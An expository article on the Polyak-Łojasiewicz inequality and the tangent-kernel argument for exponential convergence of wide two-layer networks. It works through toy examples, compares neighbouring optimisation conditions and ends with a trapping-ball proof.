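# Gradient-dominance inequalities and the exponential convergence of overparameterised networks: the kernel-eigenvalue argument and its limits

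## Training a wide network as a differential equation

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs on a set of examples match known targets. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In general, this is not guaranteed to reach a low error, because the error is a complicated function of the parameters and gradient descent can stall where that function is flat but the error is still large. Yet large networks routinely reach zero training error. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start from a 2017 experiment in which networks with far more parameters than examples reached zero training error even after the experimenters had assigned the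 labels at random.

For very wide networks and squared error, mathematicians can prove that training drives the error to zero exponentially fast, shrinking it by at least a fixed factor in every unit of training time. The proof treats training as a differential equation and follows the network's errors rather than its parameters.

### The network and its loss

Take n training points, each with an input vector xᵢ and a target number yᵢ. A two-layer network with m hidden units computes

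f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ σ(bₖ·x), with k running from 1 to m.

Hidden unit k takes a weighted sum of the input, with incoming weights bₖ, and applies a fixed function σ, commonly the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). Its output enters the total with weight aₖ. The vector w lists all the a's and b's, and m is the width. The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size as the width grows. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) simplify this network by fixing each aₖ at +1 or −1, chosen at random, and training only the incoming weights.

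The residual r is the vector of errors on the training points, rᵢ = f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the loss is L(w) = ½‖r‖². The loss is zero exactly when the network fits every point, so fitting the data perfectly means solving n equations, one per point. A network of width m whose inputs have d coordinates has p = m(d + 1) unknowns. For example, a network of width 1,000 with 784-pixel images as inputs has 785,000 unknowns. When p exceeds n, the network is overparameterised, and we can usually expect exact solutions to exist.

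A toy case illustrates most of what follows. A network with one hidden unit and σ(z) = z is trained on one point, with input 1 and target 1. Its output is ab, where a and b are its weights, so the residual is r = ab − 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The two weights have to satisfy only one equation, so the solutions form the hyperbola ab = 1.

Gradient descent replaces w by w − η∇L(w) at each step, where η is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

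dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Real training takes finite steps, but gradient flow is easier to analyse, and Du and colleagues study it first before extending the argument to finite steps.

### How the residual moves

Let J be the n-by-p matrix whose i-th row holds the derivatives of the i-th output with respect to every parameter. This is the Jacobian, and it depends on w. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ∇L = Jᵀr. A second use of the chain rule gives the motion of the residual:

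dr/dt = J (dw/dt) = −J Jᵀ r = −K(w) r, where K(w) = J(w)J(w)ᵀ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of two gradients, that of the output on point i and that of the output on point j, so it measures how far a correction for point j also shifts the output on point i. For the two-layer network the entry is a sum of two averages over the hidden units:

Kᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ σ(bₖ·xᵢ) σ(bₖ·xⱼ) + (1/m) Σₖ aₖ² (xᵢ·xⱼ) σ′(bₖ·xᵢ) σ′(bₖ·xⱼ).

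The output weights contribute the first average and the incoming weights the second. The same split appears in *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019), where the loss averages over the data, so each matrix has an extra factor of 1/n. In the simplified network of Du and colleagues, only the second average remains. A ReLU's slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so in this network Kᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs.

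In the toy case, J is the row (b, a), the kernel is the single number a² + b², and the residual follows dr/dt = −(a² + b²)r.

So far there is no approximation, and the equation holds at any width. The difficulty is that K depends on w, which moves during training. Suppose for a moment that K stayed constant. It is symmetric, and vᵀKv = ‖Jᵀv‖² is never negative, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ ≥ 0. Split the residual along these directions, with cᵢ for the component along vᵢ. The equation then falls apart into n separate ones, dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, with solutions

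cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt).

The error component along the i-th eigenvector shrinks as exp(−λᵢt), so the loss is ½ Σᵢ cᵢ(0)² exp(−2λᵢt). The component with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, shrinks most slowly, so the loss is at most L(0) exp(−2λ_min t). If λ_min is zero, any error along its eigenvector does not shrink.

An example with two training points shows what the eigenvalues mean. Suppose the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, as it might for two similar inputs. Its eigenvectors are the direction in which the two errors are equal, with eigenvalue 1.9, and the direction in which they are opposite, with eigenvalue 0.1. By time t = 5, the equal part of the error has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, while the opposite part is still at about 61 per cent. The network therefore fits the average of the two targets quickly and their difference much more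 slowly.

The kernel's eigenvalues are widely spread on real data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimated the three largest for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, using a network of width 10,000. The values are about 23.4, 0.55 and 0.40 after multiplying by 512 to undo the averaging in their loss. They then chose a target for which the starting error lay entirely along the second eigenvector, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With a constant kernel, the error should shrink along a straight line at the predicted exponential rate. Wider networks came closer to this behaviour.

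Arora and colleagues used the same decomposition to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. On two classes of MNIST images, the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. The network was slowest to fit labels built to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Results on CIFAR images were similar. So λ_min is a worst-case rate. Training can run much faster for a long while when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, but no faster rate can be guaranteed for every possible set of labels.

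### Why convexity does not help

The textbook proof of exponential convergence relies on convexity. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs but usually not in its parameters, because the outputs depend nonlinearly on the parameters.

When a model has fewer parameters than equations, its loss typically has isolated minima and is convex near each one. An overparameterised model usually has a curved set of solutions instead, all with zero loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that the loss then cannot be convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of this set. The minimisers of a convex function on a ball form a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of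 its points. When the solution set is curved, that segment leaves the set and passes through points where the loss is positive.

In the toy case, the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both solve ab = 1, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), ab is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. The loss therefore rises from zero and falls back to zero along the line between them. The same happens between any two solutions on that branch of the hyperbola, however close together they are.

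Overparameterised networks usually have bent valleys too, like the toy example. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for networks with smooth activation functions the exact solutions, if there are any, generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. "Generically" here means after an arbitrarily small change to the targets, if one is needed. At a typical solution the loss curves upwards in n directions and is flat, to second order, in the other p − n. A loss with flat directions can still be convex, as a straight trough is, but a curved solution set makes it non-convex, and the solution sets of nonlinear equations are rarely straight.

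Liu and colleagues also give an argument from second derivatives. The matrix of second derivatives of L is JᵀJ plus a sum in which each residual rᵢ multiplies the second derivatives of the i-th output. JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, but its rank is at most n, so it contributes nothing in most directions. In those directions the second term alone determines the curvature, and its sign flips when the residual changes sign from one side of the valley floor to the other. If the network's outputs curve in enough directions, the loss must therefore bend downwards at points arbitrarily close to the solution, on one side or the other. Belkin (2021) concludes in *Fit without fear* that an analysis of overparameterised training cannot rely even on local convexity.

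The residual equation suggests a different condition, that λ_min stays away from zero on the path that training takes. Along the gradient flow the loss falls at the rate rᵀKr, which is at least λ_min‖r‖², whether or not the landscape is convex. The condition cannot hold everywhere. In the toy case the kernel a² + b² vanishes at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, so a flow that starts there never moves. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, point out more generally that the training losses of standard networks have stationary points that are not global minima, which rules out a condition of this kind over the whole parameter space. Any proof therefore has to work in a region around the starting point.

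### The four premises

The standard argument for exponential convergence rests on four claims, and a different kind of failure threatens each.

1. If the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the loss all along the path (the gradient-dominance or Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality), gradient flow drives the loss to zero at least as fast as exp(−2μt), though finite steps and noisy gradient estimates can spoil this in real training.
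2. For squared error, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel can serve as μ, a link that breaks for other losses such as cross-entropy, the usual choice in classification.
3. Random starting weights make that eigenvalue positive with high probability in a wide network, unless the data contain duplicate or nearly parallel inputs, which can make it zero or too small to matter.
4. Large width keeps the eigenvalue positive along the whole path because the parameters barely move (lazy training), whereas a network that learns new features moves its kernel and may leave the region where the proof applies.

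The first two claims need only a few lines of algebra. Most of the work is in proving the fourth. The argument looks circular at first because the kernel barely changes if the parameters stay near their starting values, and they stay there if the loss falls quickly, but how quickly the loss falls depends on the kernel.

### A short chronology

Polyak published the inequality in 1963 as a condition under which gradient descent converges exponentially. In the same year, Łojasiewicz showed that real-analytic functions satisfy an inequality of this type near any critical point, possibly with a different exponent. The present name dates from *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016), which showed that the condition is weaker than the main alternatives proposed over the previous 25 years.

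Jacot and colleagues introduced the tangent kernel in 2018. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at random initialisation approaches a fixed matrix, the limit kernel, and stays there over any finite period of training on squared error. Later that year Du and colleagues proved exponential convergence over unlimited training time for a two-layer ReLU network of finite width, provided no two inputs are parallel and the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of training points and a few other quantities. Their proof tracked the network's predictions. Li and Liang; Allen-Zhu, Li and Song; and Zou and colleagues reached similar theorems in 2018 by tracking the parameters and showing that a gradient-dominance property holds along their path. Liu and colleagues later combined the inequality and the kernel in one framework that covers nonlinear systems of equations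 in general.

Much of the work since then has tried to weaken the assumptions. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) applies the inequality along individual training paths and needs only about log n hidden units when the inputs have more coordinates than there are training points. In *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, Zhang and Peyré (2026) prove exponential convergence with an explicit rate for wide networks that do learn features, but these networks lack the nonlinearity σ.

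## The gradient-dominance inequality and what it guarantees

A loss L with lowest value L* satisfies the gradient-dominance inequality, or PL inequality for short, if some constant μ > 0 makes

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L*)

true for every w. The inequality ties steepness to height: as long as the loss is well above its lowest value, the gradient has to be large. The parabola ½μx² satisfies it with equality, so a loss with constant μ is at least as steep, at every height, as that parabola is at the same height. The condition involves only the loss and its gradient at one point at a time. It makes no reference to where the minimisers are, how many there are or whether the loss is convex.

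### Exponential decay and a bound on the distance travelled

Write h = L − L* for the excess loss. Along the gradient flow, the chain rule and the PL inequality give

dh/dt = ∇L · (dw/dt) = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μh.

So the product h(t) exp(2μt) never increases, which means that h(t) ≤ h(0) exp(−2μt).

The PL inequality is necessary for this bound to hold from every starting point. The two sides of the bound are equal at time zero, so the left side must begin to fall at least as fast as the right. The left side falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² and the right side at the rate 2μh, so ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μh at the starting point, which is the PL inequality. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, states this equivalence with a constant C that equals 2μ here.

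The same inequality limits how far the parameters move. Differentiating √h instead of h gives

d(√h)/dt = −‖∇L‖² / (2√h) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖,

because one of the two factors of ‖∇L‖ is at least √(2μh). The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, so integrating the right side over all time gives −√(μ/2) times the length of the path. Since √h starts at √h(0) and cannot fall below zero, the length is at most

√(2(L(0) − L*)/μ).

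For the parabola ½μx², the flow runs straight from x₀ to the origin, a distance of |x₀|, which equals the bound. The bound therefore cannot be improved in general.

The flow's path has finite length, so it has an end point. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) uses this classical argument to show that the flow converges to a single minimiser, and therefore that a minimiser exists. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound on the path's length. If each of n residuals has size 1 at the start, then L(0) = n/2, and when L* = 0 the flow reaches a perfect fit within a distance √(n/μ) of its starting point.

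### Neighbouring conditions

Many conditions in the optimisation literature resemble the PL inequality and are easy to confuse. The table lists the ones that matter here, with w̄ denoting the minimiser nearest to w. Each inequality must hold for some μ > 0, but the same function may need a different μ for each.

| Condition | Requirement at every w |
|---|---|
| Strong convexity | L(v) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(v − w) + (μ/2)‖v − w‖² for every v |
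| Restricted secant inequality | ∇L(w)·(w − w̄) ≥ μ‖w − w̄‖² |
| Error bound | ‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w̄‖ |
| PL inequality | ‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L*) |
| Quadratic growth | L(w) − L* ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖² |
| Invexity | if ∇L(w) = 0, then L(w) = L* |

In their 2026 retrospective, Karimi and colleagues compare ten conditions, including all of these except invexity, which they treat separately. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most some constant β times the distance moved. Under that assumption,

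strong convexity ⇒ restricted secant inequality ⇒ error bound ⇔ PL inequality ⇒ quadratic growth,

and none of the one-way arrows reverses. The PL inequality also implies invexity, since a zero gradient forces the excess loss to be zero. If the loss is convex, the restricted secant inequality, the error bound, the PL inequality and quadratic growth all become equivalent. So the distinctions between them matter only for non-convex losses.

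Most of the implications have short proofs. Minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over v, with w fixed, gives L* ≥ L(w) − ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2μ), which is the PL inequality with the same μ. Quadratic growth follows from the path-length bound, because the nearest minimiser is no further away than the one the flow reaches. Combining quadratic growth with PL gives the error bound, again with the same μ. In the other direction, a Lipschitz gradient implies h ≤ (β/2)‖w − w̄‖², so the error bound with constant μ gives PL with constant μ²/β, which can be much smaller than μ.

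The function ½x₁² of two variables satisfies PL with μ = 1 but is not strongly convex, because it is flat in the x₂ direction. Fitting a linear model with more parameters than data points produces flat directions of the same kind. PL functions need not be convex either. For example, x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the inequality although its graph bends downwards around x = π/2.

In that example the negative gradient at least always points towards the minimiser. In two dimensions even this can fail. Karimi and colleagues give a function that they call the "toilet flush", which in polar coordinates is

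r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 log r)).

Its only minimiser is the origin, and a valley spirals in towards it. At the point (0.98, −0.20), at distance 1 from the origin, the inner product of the gradient with the outward direction is 2 − √26, about −3.1, whereas the restricted secant inequality requires it to be positive. Gradient flow from this point therefore first moves away from the minimiser. The function still satisfies PL with μ of about 0.01, because wherever the slope along the radius vanishes away from the origin, some slope around the circle remains. The flow follows the valley down, and the function's value falls exponentially even while the distance to the minimiser grows.

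Quadratic growth does not guarantee that gradient flow converges to a minimum. Karimi and colleagues construct a function of one variable with derivative x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1). The function has its minimum value of 0 at x = 0 and grows at least quadratically from there, but its slope also vanishes at x = 2, where its value is about 0.84. Gradient flow started anywhere to the right of 2 converges to x = 2 instead of the minimum.

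Close to a minimum, these differences mostly disappear. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, proved that for twice continuously differentiable functions the PL inequality, the error bound and quadratic growth are equivalent near a local minimum, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the constant. All three are also equivalent to the Morse–Bott property, which says that the minimisers form a smooth surface and the function curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. The stationary point at x = 2 can break the equivalence only because it lies some distance from the minimum. The toilet flush spirals all the way in, but the result does not apply to it because the function is not twice differentiable at the origin.

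### How flatness at the minimum sets the rate

Invexity on its own rules out bad stationary points but gives no rate. A minimum can be so flat that the flow reaches it only slowly, and the general Łojasiewicz inequality measures how flat it is. Near a minimum where the loss equals L*, the inequality is

‖∇L‖ ≥ c(L − L*)^θ, with c > 0 and ½ ≤ θ < 1.

The PL inequality is the case θ = ½ with c = √(2μ). A larger θ makes the requirement weaker near the minimum, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

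Along the gradient flow, the excess loss now satisfies dh/dt ≤ −c²h^(2θ). When θ = ½ the right side is proportional to h and the decay is exponential. When θ is larger than ½, the derivative of h^(−(2θ−1)) is at least (2θ − 1)c², and integrating gives

h(t) ≤ [h(0)^(−(2θ−1)) + (2θ − 1)c²t]^(−1/(2θ−1)).

This bound shrinks only as a power of time, t^(−1/(2θ−1)).

Compare x² with x⁴. For L = x², the squared slope is 4x² = 4L, so the PL inequality holds with μ = 2. The flow dx/dt = −2x has the solution x₀ exp(−2t), and the loss is x₀² exp(−4t), as the general bound predicts. For L = x⁴, the slope has size 4|x|³ = 4L^(3/4), so θ = ¾ and c = 4. The squared slope divided by twice the loss is 8x², which tends to zero at the minimum, so no positive μ works. The flow dx/dt = −4x³ makes 1/x² grow at the constant rate 8, and therefore

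L(t) = x₀⁴ / (1 + 8x₀²t)².

Starting from x₀ = 1, the loss x² falls to one millionth of its initial value by t = 3.5, while x⁴ takes until about t = 125. Reducing each loss by another factor of a million takes a further 3.5 units of time for x² and roughly 125,000 for x⁴.

The one-unit network from the previous section can show either behaviour, depending on its target. With target 1, the kernel a² + b² is at least 2 at every solution. With target 0, the loss is ½a²b². If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the loss is ½s⁴, where s is their shared value. Gradient flow then moves the weights towards the origin, where the kernel vanishes, and the loss falls like 1/t².

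The path still has finite length for every θ below 1, but not at θ = 1. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, gives the example e^(−x), whose slope has the same size as its value. Under gradient flow, the value falls like 1/t while x goes to infinity, and the function has no minimiser. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) includes all these cases in a wider family, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities, which replace the power with a more general function of the excess loss.

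### How close PL functions are to convex ones

Researchers long assumed the PL inequality without asking much about which functions satisfy it. Garrigos (2023) remarked in *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz* that most papers gave only a few toy examples of non-convex PL functions. Two recent results show that a smooth function that satisfies the inequality everywhere is surprisingly constrained.

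Ben Nejma proves that if the minimisers of a twice continuously differentiable PL function on n-dimensional space form a bounded set, the function has exactly one minimiser and is strongly convex in some region around it. Boumal and his two co-authors had shown the uniqueness earlier in a blog post. Ben Nejma's proof uses the gradient flow, which carries every point to a minimiser. Because of the path-length bound, the end point depends continuously on the starting point, so the flow continuously shrinks the whole space onto the set of minimisers. Since the whole space can shrink continuously to a single point, the set of minimisers can too, without leaving itself. The set is also a smooth surface without an edge, and a bounded surface of that kind, such as a circle or a sphere, cannot shrink to a point within itself unless it is already a single point.

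If the minimisers of a smooth function on the plane form a circle, the function must have a highest point inside the circle. The gradient is zero there although the function is above its minimum, so the PL inequality fails. The theorem depends on smoothness. For example, the squared distance to the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies the PL inequality and is minimised at every point of the interval, but its second derivative jumps at the ends.

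The solutions of an overparameterised network usually do not form a bounded set. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so solutions extend to infinity. The theorem of Boumal and colleagues covers such cases too. They prove that every infinitely differentiable function on n-dimensional space that satisfies the PL inequality globally has the form

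f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²,

where φ is a smooth map into k dimensions whose derivative has full rank k at every point, and k is the number of directions perpendicular to the set of minimisers. Minimising such a function therefore amounts to solving k equations φ(x) = 0 by least squares. The squared error of a network is already a sum of squares, so for networks the demanding part of the conclusion is the full rank at every point.

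One of their examples is ½(¼ sin 4x₁ − x₂)², which has a wavy valley and is not convex. In the new coordinate u = x₂ − ¼ sin 4x₁ it becomes ½u², whose valley is straight. A smooth change of coordinates can turn f into a convex quadratic of this kind exactly when the set of minimisers is a smoothly deformed copy of a flat space. This always holds when the set has dimension two or less. Exceptions appear from dimension three onwards, such as the Whitehead manifold, a space that can shrink to a point but is not a deformed copy of ordinary three-dimensional space. Even then, f becomes convex along shortest paths if distance is suitably redefined.

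These theorems show that PL functions have nearly the same shape as strongly convex ones, but prove much less about how fast algorithms run on them. Ben Nejma points out that the word "essentially" in his title refers to topology, not optimisation, and Boumal and colleagues leave open how strongly their change of coordinates can stretch or squeeze distances away from the minimisers. Yue, Fang and Lin (2023), in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions*, proved that for general PL functions no method that uses only gradients can improve on the rate of plain gradient descent by more than a constant factor, whereas momentum gives a much better rate under strong convexity.

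### Why networks need a local version

Gradient flow can converge to the minimum even when no global PL inequality holds. Sontag considers a problem from control theory in which the loss is (1 + k²)/(2k) for a single positive parameter k. As k increases, the loss grows without limit while its slope approaches ½, so no single μ works everywhere. From a large k, gradient flow first lowers the loss at a nearly constant rate of about ¼, and the loss then decays exponentially to its minimum. Sontag shows that the structure theorem of Boumal and colleagues still holds under a weaker condition, which allows a different constant for each upper bound on the loss. The exponential bound also still holds, because gradient flow never raises the loss above its starting value, so the constant for that value applies throughout.

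Neural networks violate the inequality more seriously, at finite points where the gradient is zero but the loss is positive. Take the two-layer ReLU network from the previous section and suppose the inputs are images with non-negative pixel values. If all incoming weights are negative, every hidden unit outputs zero on every training image, and small changes to the weights leave these outputs at zero. The gradient therefore vanishes on a whole region of parameter space, where the loss is ½‖y‖², with y the vector of targets. Gradient flow that starts in this region never moves. The region exists however many hidden units the network has. For smooth activation functions with σ(0) = 0, such as the hyperbolic tangent, setting all the weights in both layers to zero gives a stationary point with the same loss.

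The shape of the solution set can rule out a global PL inequality. In the one-unit network with target 1, the solutions form a hyperbola with two separate branches. If the inequality held everywhere, gradient flow would map the whole plane continuously onto the solutions. A continuous map cannot send the connected plane onto two separate curves, so the inequality must fail somewhere, and it fails at the origin.

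The decay proof, however, uses the inequality only at points on the path. It is enough for the inequality to hold on a region that the path never leaves, and the path-length bound indicates how large that region has to be. This is the idea of a local PL inequality, which for networks usually means

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w) for every w in a ball around the initial parameters.

Zero replaces L* here because the aim is to prove that the network can fit the data exactly. The local inequality also allows much more varied landscapes than the global one. Ben Nejma notes that the squared distance to a sphere satisfies the local inequality everywhere except near the centre, even though the minimisers are the points of the sphere itself, a bounded surface with infinitely many points.

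The PL inequality is easier to establish near a solution. Cooper's theorem gives the Morse–Bott property at a typical exact solution of a network with smooth activation functions, so by the equivalence of Rebjock and Boumal the PL inequality holds in some neighbourhood of that solution. But the neighbourhood may be tiny, and training may never enter it. To prove convergence, we need the inequality around the random starting point, without knowing whether a solution is nearby.

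Checking the inequality is not straightforward. Karimi and colleagues list this difficulty among the main criticisms of the condition, and note that two functions can each satisfy the inequality while their sum does not. The training loss is a sum with one term for each data point, so proving the inequality for each term would not prove it for the whole loss. The proof must account for how the gradients for different data points interact, which the tangent kernel describes.

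## From the smallest kernel eigenvalue to a minimum inside a ball

For squared error, the tangent kernel gives the PL inequality in one line of algebra. The gradient is ∇L = Jᵀr, so

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr ≥ λ_min(K)‖r‖² = 2λ_min(K)L.

The inequality follows from the definition of the smallest eigenvalue, and the last step uses L = ½‖r‖². If λ_min(K(w)) ≥ μ throughout a region, the local PL inequality holds there with constant μ. The kernel depends on the inputs and the parameters but not on the targets, so a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue holds for every set of labels.

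The constant in this inequality varies between papers because they scale the loss differently. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, averages the squared errors over the n data points and omits the factor ½, so the lower bound on ‖∇L‖²/L is 4λ_min/n instead of 2λ_min. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, so gradient flow follows the same path at a different speed.

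The kernel is a sum with one term for each parameter, K = Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ, where gⱼ is the j-th column of J and holds the derivatives of all n outputs with respect to parameter j. No term has a negative eigenvalue, so dropping some of the parameters cannot raise λ_min. A proof can therefore bound λ_min from below using only the layer that is easiest to analyse. Chatterjee, for example, uses only the weights of the first layer.

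At an exact solution the residuals are zero, so the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is JᵀJ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K = JJᵀ. If K is invertible, λ_min is therefore the smallest curvature of the loss in directions perpendicular to the set of solutions. Away from the solutions, the matrix of second derivatives can have negative eigenvalues, as it must somewhere because the loss is non-convex, but K never does.

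### The worst case and the actual rate

The smallest eigenvalue gives the slowest decay that any residual could have. The decay of the network's actual residual depends on the Rayleigh quotient

ρ = rᵀKr / ‖r‖².

Along the gradient flow, dL/dt = −rᵀKr = −2ρL, so the loss at time t is exactly L(0) exp(−2ρ̄t), where ρ̄ is the average of ρ up to that time. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* uses this time average, up to a constant factor, to measure convergence along individual paths. The rate ρ is the average of the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ with weights cᵢ², where cᵢ is the component of the residual along the i-th eigenvector, so it lies between the smallest eigenvalue and the largest.

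The gap between ρ and λ_min can be large. The earlier kernel, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If the two errors start at 1 and 0.8, they are nearly equal, so most of the residual lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9, and ρ starts at about 1.88. If the kernel stays constant, the loss falls to about 2 per cent of its initial value by t = 1.22. The bound from λ_min guarantees only a fall to 78 per cent by then.

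This advantage does not last. With a constant kernel, ρ can only decrease, because the flow shrinks the components with large eigenvalues fastest. In the example, ρ falls to 1 by t = 1.22 and continues towards 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue therefore describes the last phase of training correctly, unless the initial residual has no component along its eigenvector.

### When the kernel is singular

If λ_min is zero at some point, the inequality fails there for some choice of targets. Liu and colleagues prove this converse as follows. If K(w₀) is singular, there is a non-zero vector v with K(w₀)v = 0. Then ‖Jᵀv‖² = vᵀKv = 0, so Jᵀv = 0. Setting the targets to the network's outputs at w₀ minus v makes the residual there equal to v. The gradient at w₀ is then Jᵀv = 0, but the loss is ½‖v‖² > 0. No positive μ can satisfy the inequality at this point, and a gradient flow that starts there never moves.

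If a model has fewer parameters than data points, K is singular at every parameter value, because its rank cannot exceed the number of parameters. So only an overparameterised model can satisfy the inequality for every set of labels.

A singular kernel may be harmless for particular labels. Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2022), in *Convergence beyond the over-parameterized regime using Rayleigh quotients*, replace the smallest eigenvalue with a lower bound on the Rayleigh quotient of the residuals that can occur. They illustrate this with a one-parameter model that computes a linear function ax + by of a two-dimensional input. The pair (a, b) must lie on a figure-of-eight curve, and the parameter θ fixes its position on the curve. In their numerical example, every input is a multiple zᵢ of the vector (4, −1), and its target is −3zᵢ.

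The output on point i is zᵢg(θ), with g = 4a − b. The targets are also a multiple of the vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ), so the residual is too. The kernel g′(θ)²zzᵀ has rank one, so with two or more data points its smallest eigenvalue is zero at every θ. The Rayleigh quotient, however, is g′(θ)²‖z‖², which is positive wherever a small move along the curve changes the output. Robin and his two co-authors proved exponential convergence to zero loss from θ = 0 for two ways of tracing the curve with θ. The guaranteed rates differ by a factor of about 120, because in one version the point (a, b) moves much more slowly near the solution as θ changes. The model could not fit targets that were not a multiple of z, and for those targets the PL inequality must fail.

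This approach requires some knowledge of the targets or of how the residual evolves. An argument from a positive smallest eigenvalue requires neither, which is why most proofs for wide networks use one. Boumal and colleagues similarly note that, for a sum of squares, a positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of the derivative is sufficient but not necessary for the global inequality.

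Liu and colleagues estimate how common singular kernels are in an overparameterised model by counting parameters. The kernel is singular when the n rows of J are linearly dependent, so that, typically, one row is a combination of the others. That row is then determined by n − 1 coefficients instead of p free entries, so singularity imposes p − n + 1 conditions on J. If J varies with the parameters as freely as a general matrix would, the singular points form a set of dimension p − (p − n + 1) = n − 1.

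For the network of width 1,000, trained on 1,000 images, that would be a set of dimension 999 in a parameter space of dimension 785,000. In the one-unit network with one training point, n = 1 and the estimated dimension is zero, which is correct because the kernel a² + b² vanishes only at the origin.

Overparameterisation also tends to keep the eigenvalues closer together. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by treating J as a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, although such a matrix need not be the derivative of any model. The expected logarithm of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K is then below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. With n = 1,000, this bound is about 18.8 when p = 1,000 and about 6.4 when p = 2,000.

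Real networks can have much larger singular sets than the count suggests, because their derivatives cannot vary independently. K is zero when no ReLU unit is active on any training image, and the points where this happens form a region of full dimension. Larger singular sets also occur with smooth activation functions. Suppose all m hidden units of a two-layer network have the same incoming weights. The columns of J are then multiples of only d + 1 different vectors, so K is singular whenever n exceeds d + 1. These points form a set of dimension m + d. In the example above, with d = 784, the dimension is 1,784 instead of 999.

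For a smooth activation function, this set still has zero volume, so a random starting point almost surely misses it. But λ_min is also small near singular points, and how close training comes to them determines the constant μ. A proof therefore needs an explicit lower bound on λ_min throughout a region that contains the whole training path.

### The trapping argument

Consider a closed ball of radius R around the initial parameters, and suppose that the local PL inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL holds on it. The exponential bound applies only for as long as the flow stays in the ball, so we need to rule out that it leaves. The September 2026 version of Chatterjee's paper gives a simple criterion for this:

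L(0) < μR²/2.

Chatterjee writes the condition as 4L(0) < R²α, where α is the greatest lower bound of ‖∇L‖²/L over points in the ball with positive loss, so α = 2μ. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales both sides equally, so the condition is the same for summed and averaged errors. For L = ½‖r‖², it becomes ‖r(0)‖ < R√μ.

If the criterion holds and the loss is non-negative and twice continuously differentiable, the flow stays in the ball for all time and converges to a point w* with L(w*) = 0. Moreover,

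L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2μt) and ‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ R exp(−μt).

The proof reuses the path-length bound from the previous section. Suppose that the flow does reach the boundary of the ball, and let T be the first time that it does so. Up to time T the path lies in the ball, so the PL inequality holds along it. As before, √L then falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2) times the speed of the parameters. The length of the path up to time T is therefore at most

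√(2/μ) (√L(0) − √L(T)) ≤ √(2L(0)/μ) < R,

where the last step is the criterion. But a path from the centre of a ball to its boundary has length at least R. This is a contradiction, so the flow never reaches the boundary.

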